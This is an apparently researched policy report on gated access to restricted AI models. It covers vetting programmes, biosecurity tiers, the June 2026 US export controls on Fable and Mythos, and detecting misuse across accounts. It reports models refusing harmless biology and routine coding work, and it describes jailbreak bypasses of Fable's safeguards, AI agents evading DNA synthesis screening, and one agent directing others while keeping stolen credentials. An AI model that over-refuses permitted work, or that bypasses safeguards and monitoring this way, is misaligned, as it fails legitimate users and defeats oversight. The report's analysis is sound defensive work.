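Applicants for the first two kinds also name a security contact and the company officer who signs off the application. They need a separate approval for each service or product, and can't edit or withdraw an application after sending it. Anthropic aims to decide within about a week.

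A managed service puts a person between the model and the customer. That person can ask why a small accountancy firm wants a test of a bank's login page, a request that software might not flag. But the staff can prompt the model and see everything it produces, so the service is only as trustworthy as its staff. A constrained product can serve thousands of customers without a person reviewing each result. Anthropic is more cautious about what such a product may do, and restricting it to Defense Access seems sensible given the lack of review.

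A product counts as unconstrained if customers can use it to prompt the restricted model. Many security products have a chat window, but they could presumably avoid exclusion by running the chat on another model, as Claude Security does.

A company that uses the model to serve customers without explicit approval violates the programme's terms, and Anthropic can remove it from the programme. This is a considerable penalty for a security firm, which would also lose the model for its own work. A firm can reduce the risk of accidental violations by keeping customers' requests in a workspace without programme access. Firms on the Team plan don't have that option, so Anthropic tells them not to serve customers from an account with programme access until Anthropic approves the service. The penalty will deter established firms if Anthropic can tell customers' scans from internal ones, but the difference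 may not be obvious from the code.

### What the developer knows about the end customer

Anthropic asks a security company to say who uses its constrained product. Anthropic's guide doesn't ask for a list of names, so a description such as "hospitals and local governments" could be enough. Anthropic can therefore vet the company thoroughly and still not know whose code the model is reading.

Data retention lets Anthropic examine the requests it receives. But if the security company sends all its customers' scans through one account, Anthropic may see a suspicious request without knowing which customer sent it. Anthropic would then have to ask the company or suspend the whole product. The company could avoid this by giving each customer a code number and attaching it to that customer's requests. Anthropic could then block one customer without learning its name, and ask for the name only with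 good reason.

Some of this may already be in the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum, a contract that every company applying for external use must accept. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* say that it shows customers any additional programme terms before it grants access, but the addendum does not seem to be public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether partners have to check their customers' identities, keep records of each scan or report abuse within a set time. It is odd that the rules for passing results to thousands of others are harder to find than the detailed requirements Anthropic publishes for a company that uses the model on its own systems.

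Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* covers models that Google designates as advanced, including Mythos. If a reseller's customers haven't agreed to Google's own terms, the reseller must put equivalent obligations in its contracts with them and give Google the right to enforce those obligations directly. Google may still not know who the customers are, but it can bring a legal claim against any customer that breaches them.

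Anthropic is stricter with outside platforms that give users more direct access to Claude. Each user has to get an enrolment link from the platform, connect their account to Anthropic's verification portal and apply individually. Anthropic then knows who the end user is even though another company runs the service. Users of a constrained product skip this step, so the arrangement relies more on the product's limited output being safe.

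### Cloud platforms as intermediaries

A cloud provider that runs Claude on its own servers is an intermediary too, and customers' requests may never reach Anthropic. According to Anthropic's terms, it has no access to customers' requests or the model's answers for most models on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Many companies choose a cloud platform partly for this reason. For a restricted model, this arrangement makes it difficult for the developer to find out whether a cloud account belongs to an organisation it has vetted and to monitor what the account does.

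Account linking addresses the identity problem. An organisation signs in to Anthropic's portal and gives the number of its cloud account. It then runs a command or creates a special permission in the account, which only an administrator can do. This proves that the applicant controls the account and hasn't just copied its number.

On most platforms, access stays off after approval until an administrator turns on the chosen tier for the linked accounts. Mythos becomes available about five business days after approval. On Google's platform, the customer must also accept Google's addendum and turn on data sharing for each model and location. These separate steps are tedious, but they stop one approval from opening the model to every project in a large company. Anthropic advises organisations with several tiers to keep each tier in its own cloud account, workspace or role.

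Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* says that Google keeps logs of every Mythos request and answer for up to 30 days. It does the same for Opus and Sonnet when customers use them through the verification programme. Google and the model's developer both monitor use by running automated tools on these logs, and Google's staff may look at flagged requests. Google stores the logs outside the customer's account, which makes them harder to delete for an intruder who takes over that account.

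### Why access on Amazon Bedrock is limited

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Amazon's customers could use the models on Bedrock only if they agreed to send their requests and the answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and might have people review them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) notes that data from every earlier Claude model had stayed within AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* complained that "the broker is now a passthrough". That is a fair point about privacy, but a developer can't monitor how its models are used without seeing some of the data.

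Amazon has since changed the rule for Fable. The European cloud edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS itself keeps all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, and that its staff may review what the classifiers flag. AWS doesn't share the records with the developer. It has in effect taken over part of the developer's monitoring.

The same document says AWS stores flagged traffic from most OpenAI models for automated checks and doesn't pass it on. If this also applies to the Daybreak models on Bedrock, OpenAI knows who their customers are but sees little of what those customers do.

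Anthropic still restricts the verification programme on Bedrock. It says the programme normally requires people to review automated safety flags, which Bedrock doesn't yet support. This seems inconsistent with AWS's statement that its staff may review flagged Fable traffic. Neither company explains the discrepancy, but AWS's review may cover only Fable, since the AWS document doesn't mention Mythos, or Anthropic may want its own staff to review the flags.

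On Bedrock, Anthropic currently admits only customers that are exempt from data retention to the programme. Others must wait for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a planned arrangement in which customers store the records themselves. It is a little strange that the customers admitted are those who leave the fewest records. Anthropic presumably grants exemptions only to organisations it trusts, so it is relying on vetting these customers because it can't rely on monitoring them.

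unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported on 1 December that Mythos 5.2 had also become available through Bedrock in AWS GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud for US government work. Public-sector security teams need approval from the verification programme and must meet additional requirements. Anthropic can verify a government department's identity fairly easily, but an intruder using the department's account would appear equally legitimate.

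## Verified access for biology research

Members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program still face the company's biology safeguards. Life scientists who want those loosened apply separately to the Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI has its own access programmes for biology. Applicants to these programmes study viruses, design drugs or develop vaccines, and some of what they need to know could also help someone make a weapon.

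### Anthropic's programme

Since Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, verification mainly means fewer interruptions for biologists. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that Fable 5.1 could redirect a biology request to another model, Opus 5, when a classifier flagged it. A scientist running the same analysis on hundreds of proteins might therefore get answers from both models. IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and any switch.

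Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the company developed its biology access programme with the US government. In early September researchers could join only by invitation, but by late November Anthropic was asking life scientists to apply. Its page for Mythos 5.2 describes the users as "vetted organizations" and gives no other conditions. The guide for security teams lists acceptable certificates and seat limits, but the Mythos page doesn't state whether a small university laboratory would qualify or which biology requests the model would still refuse.

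Protein design gives some idea of what verified users gain. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 on designing binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target and form the basis of many drugs. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Whether the safeguards are on probably matters more to a drug designer than which of these two models they use.

By default, Mythos users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. The current exception for customers with zero data retention mentions only the Cyber Verification Program, so the requirement may deter a drug company with unpatented molecules to protect.

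Anthropic also sells laboratories a team plan, which offers more use of Claude but not access to the restricted biology capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution verifies their status and can then add the other researchers. This is a sensible way to sell subscriptions, but it would be risky for a restricted model because Anthropic would be admitting researchers it hadn't checked.

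### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations the company's mainline models for biological work. Organisations that want its "most bio-capable models" apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, which is meant for frontier research. The help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a less restricted version of OpenAI's services for selected institutions already under contract with the company. OpenAI acknowledges there that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

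For the mainline models, applicants must prove their identity, their place in the organisation and their authority to act for it. The research also has to fit the institution's mission. Vaccine research at a vaccine institute would fit easily, but a marketing company that wanted help growing viruses would have to explain why.

The approved uses include developing drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests, public-health work, genomics, biosafety research and supervised teaching. But an organisation may do only the work described in its approved application. A laboratory approved to develop a diagnostic test would break the terms by using its access for an unrelated virus project, even if the model answered every question. The terms limit access by purpose and don't list the questions that the models will still refuse.

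The institution is also responsible for much of the oversight. It declares that it has a named person who oversees use of the programme, channels for reporting misconduct, and controls against dishonest insiders, such as regular access reviews. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorised access or misuse. If someone uses the institution's credentials in breach of the terms, the institution must also cover what OpenAI owes third parties as a result, unless it is a government body that the law forbids to agree to this.

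That last clause gives a university a strong reason to care who has the password. But it would do little for the victims of an epidemic, since the damage could far exceed what the university could pay.

### How biology differs from cybersecurity

A developer can ask an institution to vouch for a biologist who handles dangerous organisms, because that work usually requires a laboratory belonging to an institution with safety staff, managers and rules about who may enter. A security researcher may instead work alone and prove their skill with a public record of flaws found. Institutional vouching works less well for biologists who only use computers, and it favours researchers at large, well-known institutions.

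The harm from biological misuse is also harder to undo. When a model reveals a software flaw, the software's maker can write a patch that protects every customer who installs it from that attack. A vaccine, by contrast, takes time to develop and deliver, and people may die in the meantime. An answer about a pathogen may also stay useful for decades, even if the provider closes the user's account.

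By the earlier formula, if misuse does a million times as much harm as honest use does good, the developer can tolerate only about one dishonest sender in a million. Checking passports and university affiliations is not that reliable, so the model should refuse the most dangerous questions even from verified biologists. It is difficult to decide which questions those are.

A computer attack can be carried out entirely on a computer, but someone making a biological weapon has to obtain materials and succeed at laboratory work. Each of these steps gives other people a chance to stop them.

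### How BioTIER sorts biological questions

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) propose boundaries between access tiers. Their benchmark, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, contains 542 questions written by 15 specialists with doctorates. Reviewers checked each question in three rounds and had to agree before including it.

| Set | Questions | What it covers | Who should get answers |
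|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Obtaining live high-risk pathogens, evading checks on DNA orders, judging the pandemic potential of engineered organisms | Nobody, except specially vetted people who test whether developers have removed the knowledge |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | 149 | Detailed methods for engineering, growing and measuring viruses | Verified scientists whose institution oversees their work |
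| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

A further tag marks questions about government-regulated pathogens and toxins. A developer could use it to block answers to those questions even for verified scientists. For the Catastrophe Avoidance set, Marshall and colleagues want developers to remove the material from training data, in addition to having models refuse questions about it.

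Verified scientists should be able to ask 37% of the 398 questions in the first two sets. A public model that refused all 398 would get a perfect score on this part of the benchmark but be of little use to a virologist, which is a good argument for a separate tier.

Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models from ten developers each question ten times. They counted a response as an answer if it contained the substance of what the user had asked for, even with warnings attached. The models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the questions in the two restricted sets, and every open-weight model refused fewer than half.

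Most models answered more than 98% of the Related Biology questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best at refusing dangerous questions, answered 76.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. Most of the questions they wrongly refused were close to the boundary with dangerous ones, such as general questions about virology or biosafety, so a virologist would probably notice the problem much more than a botanist.

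The four models that refused most shared a weakness. Of the restricted questions they answered, 42–45% were on a single theme, which Marshall and colleagues don't name for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that theme. An average refusal rate can hide a gap like this, even though one gap is enough for an attacker.

The results also changed quickly. Marshall and colleagues tested four models in May and again on 2 July, with the same questions and grading:

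| Model | Restricted questions refused in May | Refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

All four answered nearly the same share of harmless questions both times, so Gemini improved without becoming much less useful to ordinary users. The declines of Grok and GPT-5.5 are a reason not to rely on an old safety score, even when the model's name hasn't changed.

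BioTIER doesn't measure whether an answer was correct or useful, so confident bad advice counts the same as good advice. Each test was a single plain question, with no jailbreaks or long conversations. Marshall and colleagues tested publicly available models, so the results can't show whether a verified tier would separate the two restricted sets correctly. Several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER's development, though Marshall and colleagues say that funders had no part in choosing the questions or analysing the results.

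### Obstacles to a verified tier

Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is far from working. They list five obstacles: people may share credentials, institutions oversee research differently, someone has to be able to monitor use, applicants may fake their identities, and a developer can verify a person's identity much more easily than their intent.

Credential sharing is a particular concern in laboratories, where students and visitors come and go and a team may treat a paid account as shared equipment. Personal logins and security keys would help. OpenAI requires institutions to review access regularly, which should catch some accounts belonging to people who have left, if the institutions carry out the reviews.

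Uneven oversight is harder to fix. One university's biosafety committee may read every proposal closely, while another's rarely meets. A developer that accepts both universities relies on the weaker committee. If it accepts only famous institutions, it excludes good scientists in poorer countries, which was one of Wybitul's worries about requiring certificates.

As for intent, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that insiders can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring. OpenAI requires a named person to watch for such insiders, and colleagues may notice a change in someone that software would miss.

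### The comparison with DNA synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order also decide which customers to serve. A researcher can design a sequence on a computer and receive the DNA by post, so a company may check both the sequence and the buyer before sending it. Chan and colleagues call synthesis a "critical control point" because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule.

Checking the sequence is like judging a request to a model by its text. Synthesis companies have often checked orders for similarity to known dangerous sequences, but AI tools can now design proteins that do the same job as natural ones and have quite different sequences. Chan and colleagues report that in ABC-Bench, a test of biological tasks for AI agents, every agent did better than the median human expert on a set of tasks that included evading synthesis screening. The tasks were done on a computer, so doing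 well at them doesn't mean that anyone could build the organism.

As sequence checks become less effective, DNA suppliers have to rely more on checking their customers. These checks have the same problems as a developer's vetting, since a real company can have a dishonest employee, and a buyer refused by one supplier can try another that is less careful. Chan and colleagues also note the spread of benchtop machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory. Unless the manufacturer builds in a check, the owner may never have to explain to anyone what the DNA is for.

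AI developers also apply their restrictions unevenly, so someone whom Claude refuses can ask a different model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 restricted questions at least some of the time, and adding more models raised the total only to 388.

Vetting by AI developers and customer screening by DNA synthesis companies are more useful together. A person who gets a dangerous answer from an open-weight model may still need to buy DNA, and a synthesis company can refuse to sell it. If governments want one check that covers users of every model, customer screening at synthesis companies looks like a better place to start than any one developer's sign-up page.

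### What restriction buys

Withholding models' answers protects people only if those answers would help someone do dangerous laboratory work. The best direct evidence on whether they do comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), in which Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with or without language models. The tasks were modelled on parts of a process for producing a virus from its genetic material. Of the novices with models, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had just the internet.

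About four novices succeeded with a model and five without, a difference that is not statistically significant. A rough calculation from these figures puts the plausible effect of a model between a fall of nine percentage points in the success rate and a rise of six. The trial therefore can't rule out that models nearly doubled novices' chances of success. Novices with models did make modestly more progress on intermediate steps. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

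Models help much more with work done on a computer. Chan and colleagues describe another 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory problems, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Someone who can answer a written question may still be unable to do the experiment. But one analysis that Chan and colleagues cite argues that people overrate the importance of hands-on skill, and claims that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

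Developers treat newer models as more dangerous than the trial alone would suggest. Marshall and colleagues summarise their published assessments:

- Anthropic applied safeguards equivalent to its AI Safety Level 3 to Claude Opus 4.8, because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. It judged that the model had not reached the next threshold, CB-2, which concerns helping experts and creating novel weapons.
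- OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for biological and chemical risk.
- Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its Critical Capability Level for such weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did reach an earlier alert threshold, and the company took precautions with both.

These ratings are hard to compare, since each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them. "Could plausibly help" is also a much lower standard than a measured effect in a laboratory. The lower standard may be right when the possible harm is a pandemic, but it means the ratings can't replace another trial with current models.

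Anthropic has also said it found cases where its systems could have been used to help develop biological weapons. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps up AI drug programme* notes that the claim met some scepticism.

Restricting access probably adds little protection against complete beginners, at least with models of the trial's generation, because the laboratory work stops most of them anyway. Chan and colleagues think that people with some university training in biology may gain more from a model, since they can ask better questions and recognise a bad answer. They are also the most likely to have a laboratory, an institution to vouch for them and a good reason to apply for verified access. A developer that loosens its biology safeguards should therefore worry at least as much about what researchers do after they are approved as about applicants with false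 credentials.

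## Access lists set by the US government in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI normally decide who may use their restricted models. In June 2026 the US government took over part of that decision. It imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two new models, then let organisations on a government list use one of them again. It also asked OpenAI to release a model to a small group first.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
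|---|---|
| 2 June | President Donald Trump signs an executive order on voluntary government review of advanced models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic turns both off for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 approved customers |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the restrictions |
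| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to the public |
| 4 August | The White House goes over its review framework with invited companies, but does not plan to publish it |

### The executive order

The White House's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design a review process. They would develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

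The order describes this framework as voluntary and says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. But that limit applies only to that section. The Commerce Department already had powers under export law, and it used them ten days later.

Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the voluntary approach, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. He worried about how much discretion the NSA director would have and how the government would choose trusted partners.

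### What the directive required

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It covered Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public days earlier, and Mythos 5, its counterpart with fewer safeguards.

Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, based on a copy of the letter, reports that it threatened civil and criminal penalties. The letter, as quoted by Bloomberg, required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person". The rule also applied inside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

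The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision or was required to. Ordinary licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

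*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

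### Whether using a model is an export

Export law covers sending controlled technology abroad and releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A conversation with Fable may not fit either description, because the user receives answers while the model's weights stay on the server.

BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, and Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have that power.

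Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Commerce might defend its position by pointing to distillation, in which a foreign company could send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Access would then give away some of the technology even though the weights never moved. The essay replies that export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The possibility of extracting a technology has therefore not been enough in the past to make something a deemed export.

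On the military-intelligence ground, Mayer Brown accepts that the risk of these models reaching foreign intelligence services has some basis in the public record. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it against every foreign person.

Commerce's case looks weak when applied to people who only use a model remotely. It is stronger for the few Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights, because the essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never have to decide the question.

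### A nationality rule on a cloud service

Anthropic turned the models off for everyone, although the directive did not order it to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Asking every user for a passport would have taken time and still missed some users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many requests do not come from a person who has logged in to Claude. They may come from a sales tool or coding system that a company has built with the model, or from a software agent that calls it automatically. If a Canadian employee in the company's Chicago office uses that tool, Anthropic sees a request from an American company.

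A customer could check its own employees, but would first have to find every tool that used the model. Some tools switch to the newest model automatically, so a customer might have been using Fable 5 without choosing it. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to look for such connections and record when they shut them off.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who will misuse a model. Even a perfectly enforced nationality rule would have kept out a foreign employee of an American hospital and admitted an American criminal. The rule would make more sense for keeping a model from foreign governments, though a foreign intelligence service might be able to use an American's account.

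### The dispute over Fable's safeguards

The government was worried that someone had found a way to get round Fable's safeguards and use the abilities it shares with Mythos. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said that Amazon had raised the problem and that Anthropic had not responded seriously. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) adds that officials were reportedly concerned about Chinese access to Mythos.

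Press reports summarised by Mayer Brown described a serious bypass that gave access to the model's unrestricted cyber capabilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing exploits. On the night of the shutdown, however, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It had received no written details of the government's concern.

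Anthropic distinguishes between narrow jailbreaks, which get some forbidden help in particular circumstances, and universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. It said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic thinks every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. It tries to make universal jailbreaks hard to find and relies on monitoring to catch any that people do find. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new model.

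Many security experts took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook and now chief product officer at the AI security company Corridor, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that the signatories included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, and believed the flagged problem also existed in other leading models. The letter had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June.

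Stamos later said he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. If he is right, the bypass added almost no harm (H in the earlier formula), and removing Fable protected almost nobody.

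Kessler defended the decision in July. When asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had contacted the White House, he said the decision was not based on a phone call. He said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce. Commerce has apparently not published an assessment of Fable.

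Anthropic and Stamos seem more convincing on the public evidence, because they made specific claims that other experts could check against other models. The government could have seen a better demonstration than Anthropic did, or had intelligence about who was trying to use the models, but it is hard to give much weight to evidence that outsiders cannot examine.

Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards before the model returned. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the new safeguards addressed the risk Amazon's researchers had identified. Within days, some users complained that Fable was blocking basic biology questions and restricting more coding work. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding tasks would go to an Opus model instead.

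### The lists of 26 June

Lutnick's second letter, dated 26 June, lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex. It also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so access now depended on whether a person's employer was on the list rather than on their nationality. Anthropic described those approved as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

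Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline for another five days. The longer delay is consistent with the government's concern, because a bypass of Fable's safeguards matters most when anyone can try it. The organisations on the list already had permission to use a model with fewer safeguards.

OpenAI announced its preview of GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day and said the government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. The Associated Press reported that the administration approved roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. OpenAI, as quoted by Mayer Brown, said only that their participation "has been shared with the government". It is unclear whether officials chose the customers or checked a list OpenAI had written.

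OpenAI cooperated but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The preview lasted 13 days. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, objected that the administration was deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight" (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

### The trusted partner list

In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which government and companies would find and fix software flaws. According to an unnamed person cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the clearinghouse would let the White House decide which companies could use new models. One of CNBC's sources said that future rollouts would need explicit government approval for each partner.

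A White House official denied this to CNBC and said decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". But when Kessler was asked at the House hearing how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's process. After 12 June, a developer would have good reason to comply even if it is formally free to refuse.

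The framework meant to settle these matters is secret, although the order requires only the benchmarking process to be classified. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that officials from across the administration would take part in the review, with no single office in charge. The models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Axios could not establish which organisations would count as trusted partners or whether foreign governments could qualify.

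The Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the names of the partners or the reasoning behind any decision. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Start-ups have to guess at rules that some large companies have read and can prepare for.

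The uncertainty continued in September. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America. There is no published application form or standard for companies that want early access to a new model. Anthropic's list of security requirements for Red Team Access is far more useful to an applicant, though it also has gaps.

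By early December the list's status was still unclear. The administration had apparently not published names or criteria, or announced that it had dropped the programme. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* covers a White House meeting on 3 December about a voluntary safety accord with six companies. The report gives the dates they set for outside auditors and internal controls but does not mention trusted partners.

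Developers were again describing access as their own decision. In late November Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 to organisations that passed its verification programmes, without mentioning a government list. The government's trusted partner list and a developer's own tiers could coexist, because the list covers early access to new models and the tiers continue after release. But Anthropic reviews applicants for Specialized Access with the US government, so the government still has some control over individual customers.

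### What the government can add

A developer can check an applicant's passport and business registration, but not classified files. An intelligence agency might know that a respectable-looking company is a front for a foreign government, or that a criminal group has bought it. This is probably the best argument for a government role in vetting, since documents are least likely to expose a well-prepared front company. By the earlier formula, removing such applicants would lower the share of misusers (p). No public evidence shows how often the government has rejected applicants on this basis, or whether doing so has ever kept a dangerous one out.

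A government can also apply one decision to several developers. At present, an applicant whom Anthropic rejects can try OpenAI, possibly without either company knowing about the other application. Shared warnings would close this gap, but an honest company wrongly marked as suspicious could then lose access everywhere.

Officials might also help defenders whom developers overlook. The June order directs agencies to make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get. This doesn't require a secret list, and it could do more good than adding another large company to one.

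### What the June restrictions cost

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, or roughly 9% of the lead over open-weight models if that lead is about seven months. This figure overstates the loss to defenders, who could still use Opus 4.8 and other developers' models. But the lead may have been shorter than seven months. CNBC reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled on 17 July, had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 in performance.

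The approved organisations lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, although Anthropic had already vetted the model's users and the dispute was about Fable. The Commerce Department could have avoided much of this disruption by exempting vetted defenders in its letter of 12 June. It could have used Anthropic's existing partners as a temporary access list and removed any it distrusted.

Foreign defenders got less access than American ones. Anthropic had extended Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries at the start of June, but the organisations it described as approved on 26 June were all in the United States. An electricity company abroad may run the same software as an American one, and attackers who break into a foreign supplier can sometimes reach its American customers.

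*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute could test them. The institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. If it has to wait for a US review, developers will have less time to fix any flaws it finds.

Without published reasons, all these drawbacks are harder to justify. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The government could keep its intelligence secret and still publish its general criteria, set a deadline for decisions, and let rejected organisations appeal to someone who can read the classified evidence. These steps would also partly address RUSI's complaint about accountability, which applies to a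 secret government list at least as much as to a developer's own tiers.

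## Detecting misuse when customers do not want their data kept

A developer can monitor approved customers much better if it has a record of their earlier requests, but many customers, particularly banks, hospitals and law firms, don't want an AI company to keep one. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each designed a system that searches customers' records for misuse without letting the developer's staff read them.

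### Why harmless-looking requests can add up

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation could come from a student or a network engineer, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in.

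A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it helps to consider an account's requests together. Suppose one account in 5,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are five times as likely as other users to ask each of four questions. If an account's user asks one of them, the chance that the user is an attacker is still only about 1 in 1,000. If the user asks all four, the odds rise 625 times (5 × 5 × 5 × 5), and the chance is about 1 in 9. Software that judges each request separately and keeps no record of it can never put the chance above about 1 in 1,000. The real gain would be smaller, because the calculation treats the four questions as independent, and honest penetration testers tend to ask all of them too.

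Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it stores some information about it. It might not need the full text. A tally for each account would be enough to count the four questions, but it would leave no text to review if someone later wanted to check an alert.

Attackers can also divide the work among AI agents. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which one agent gave attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

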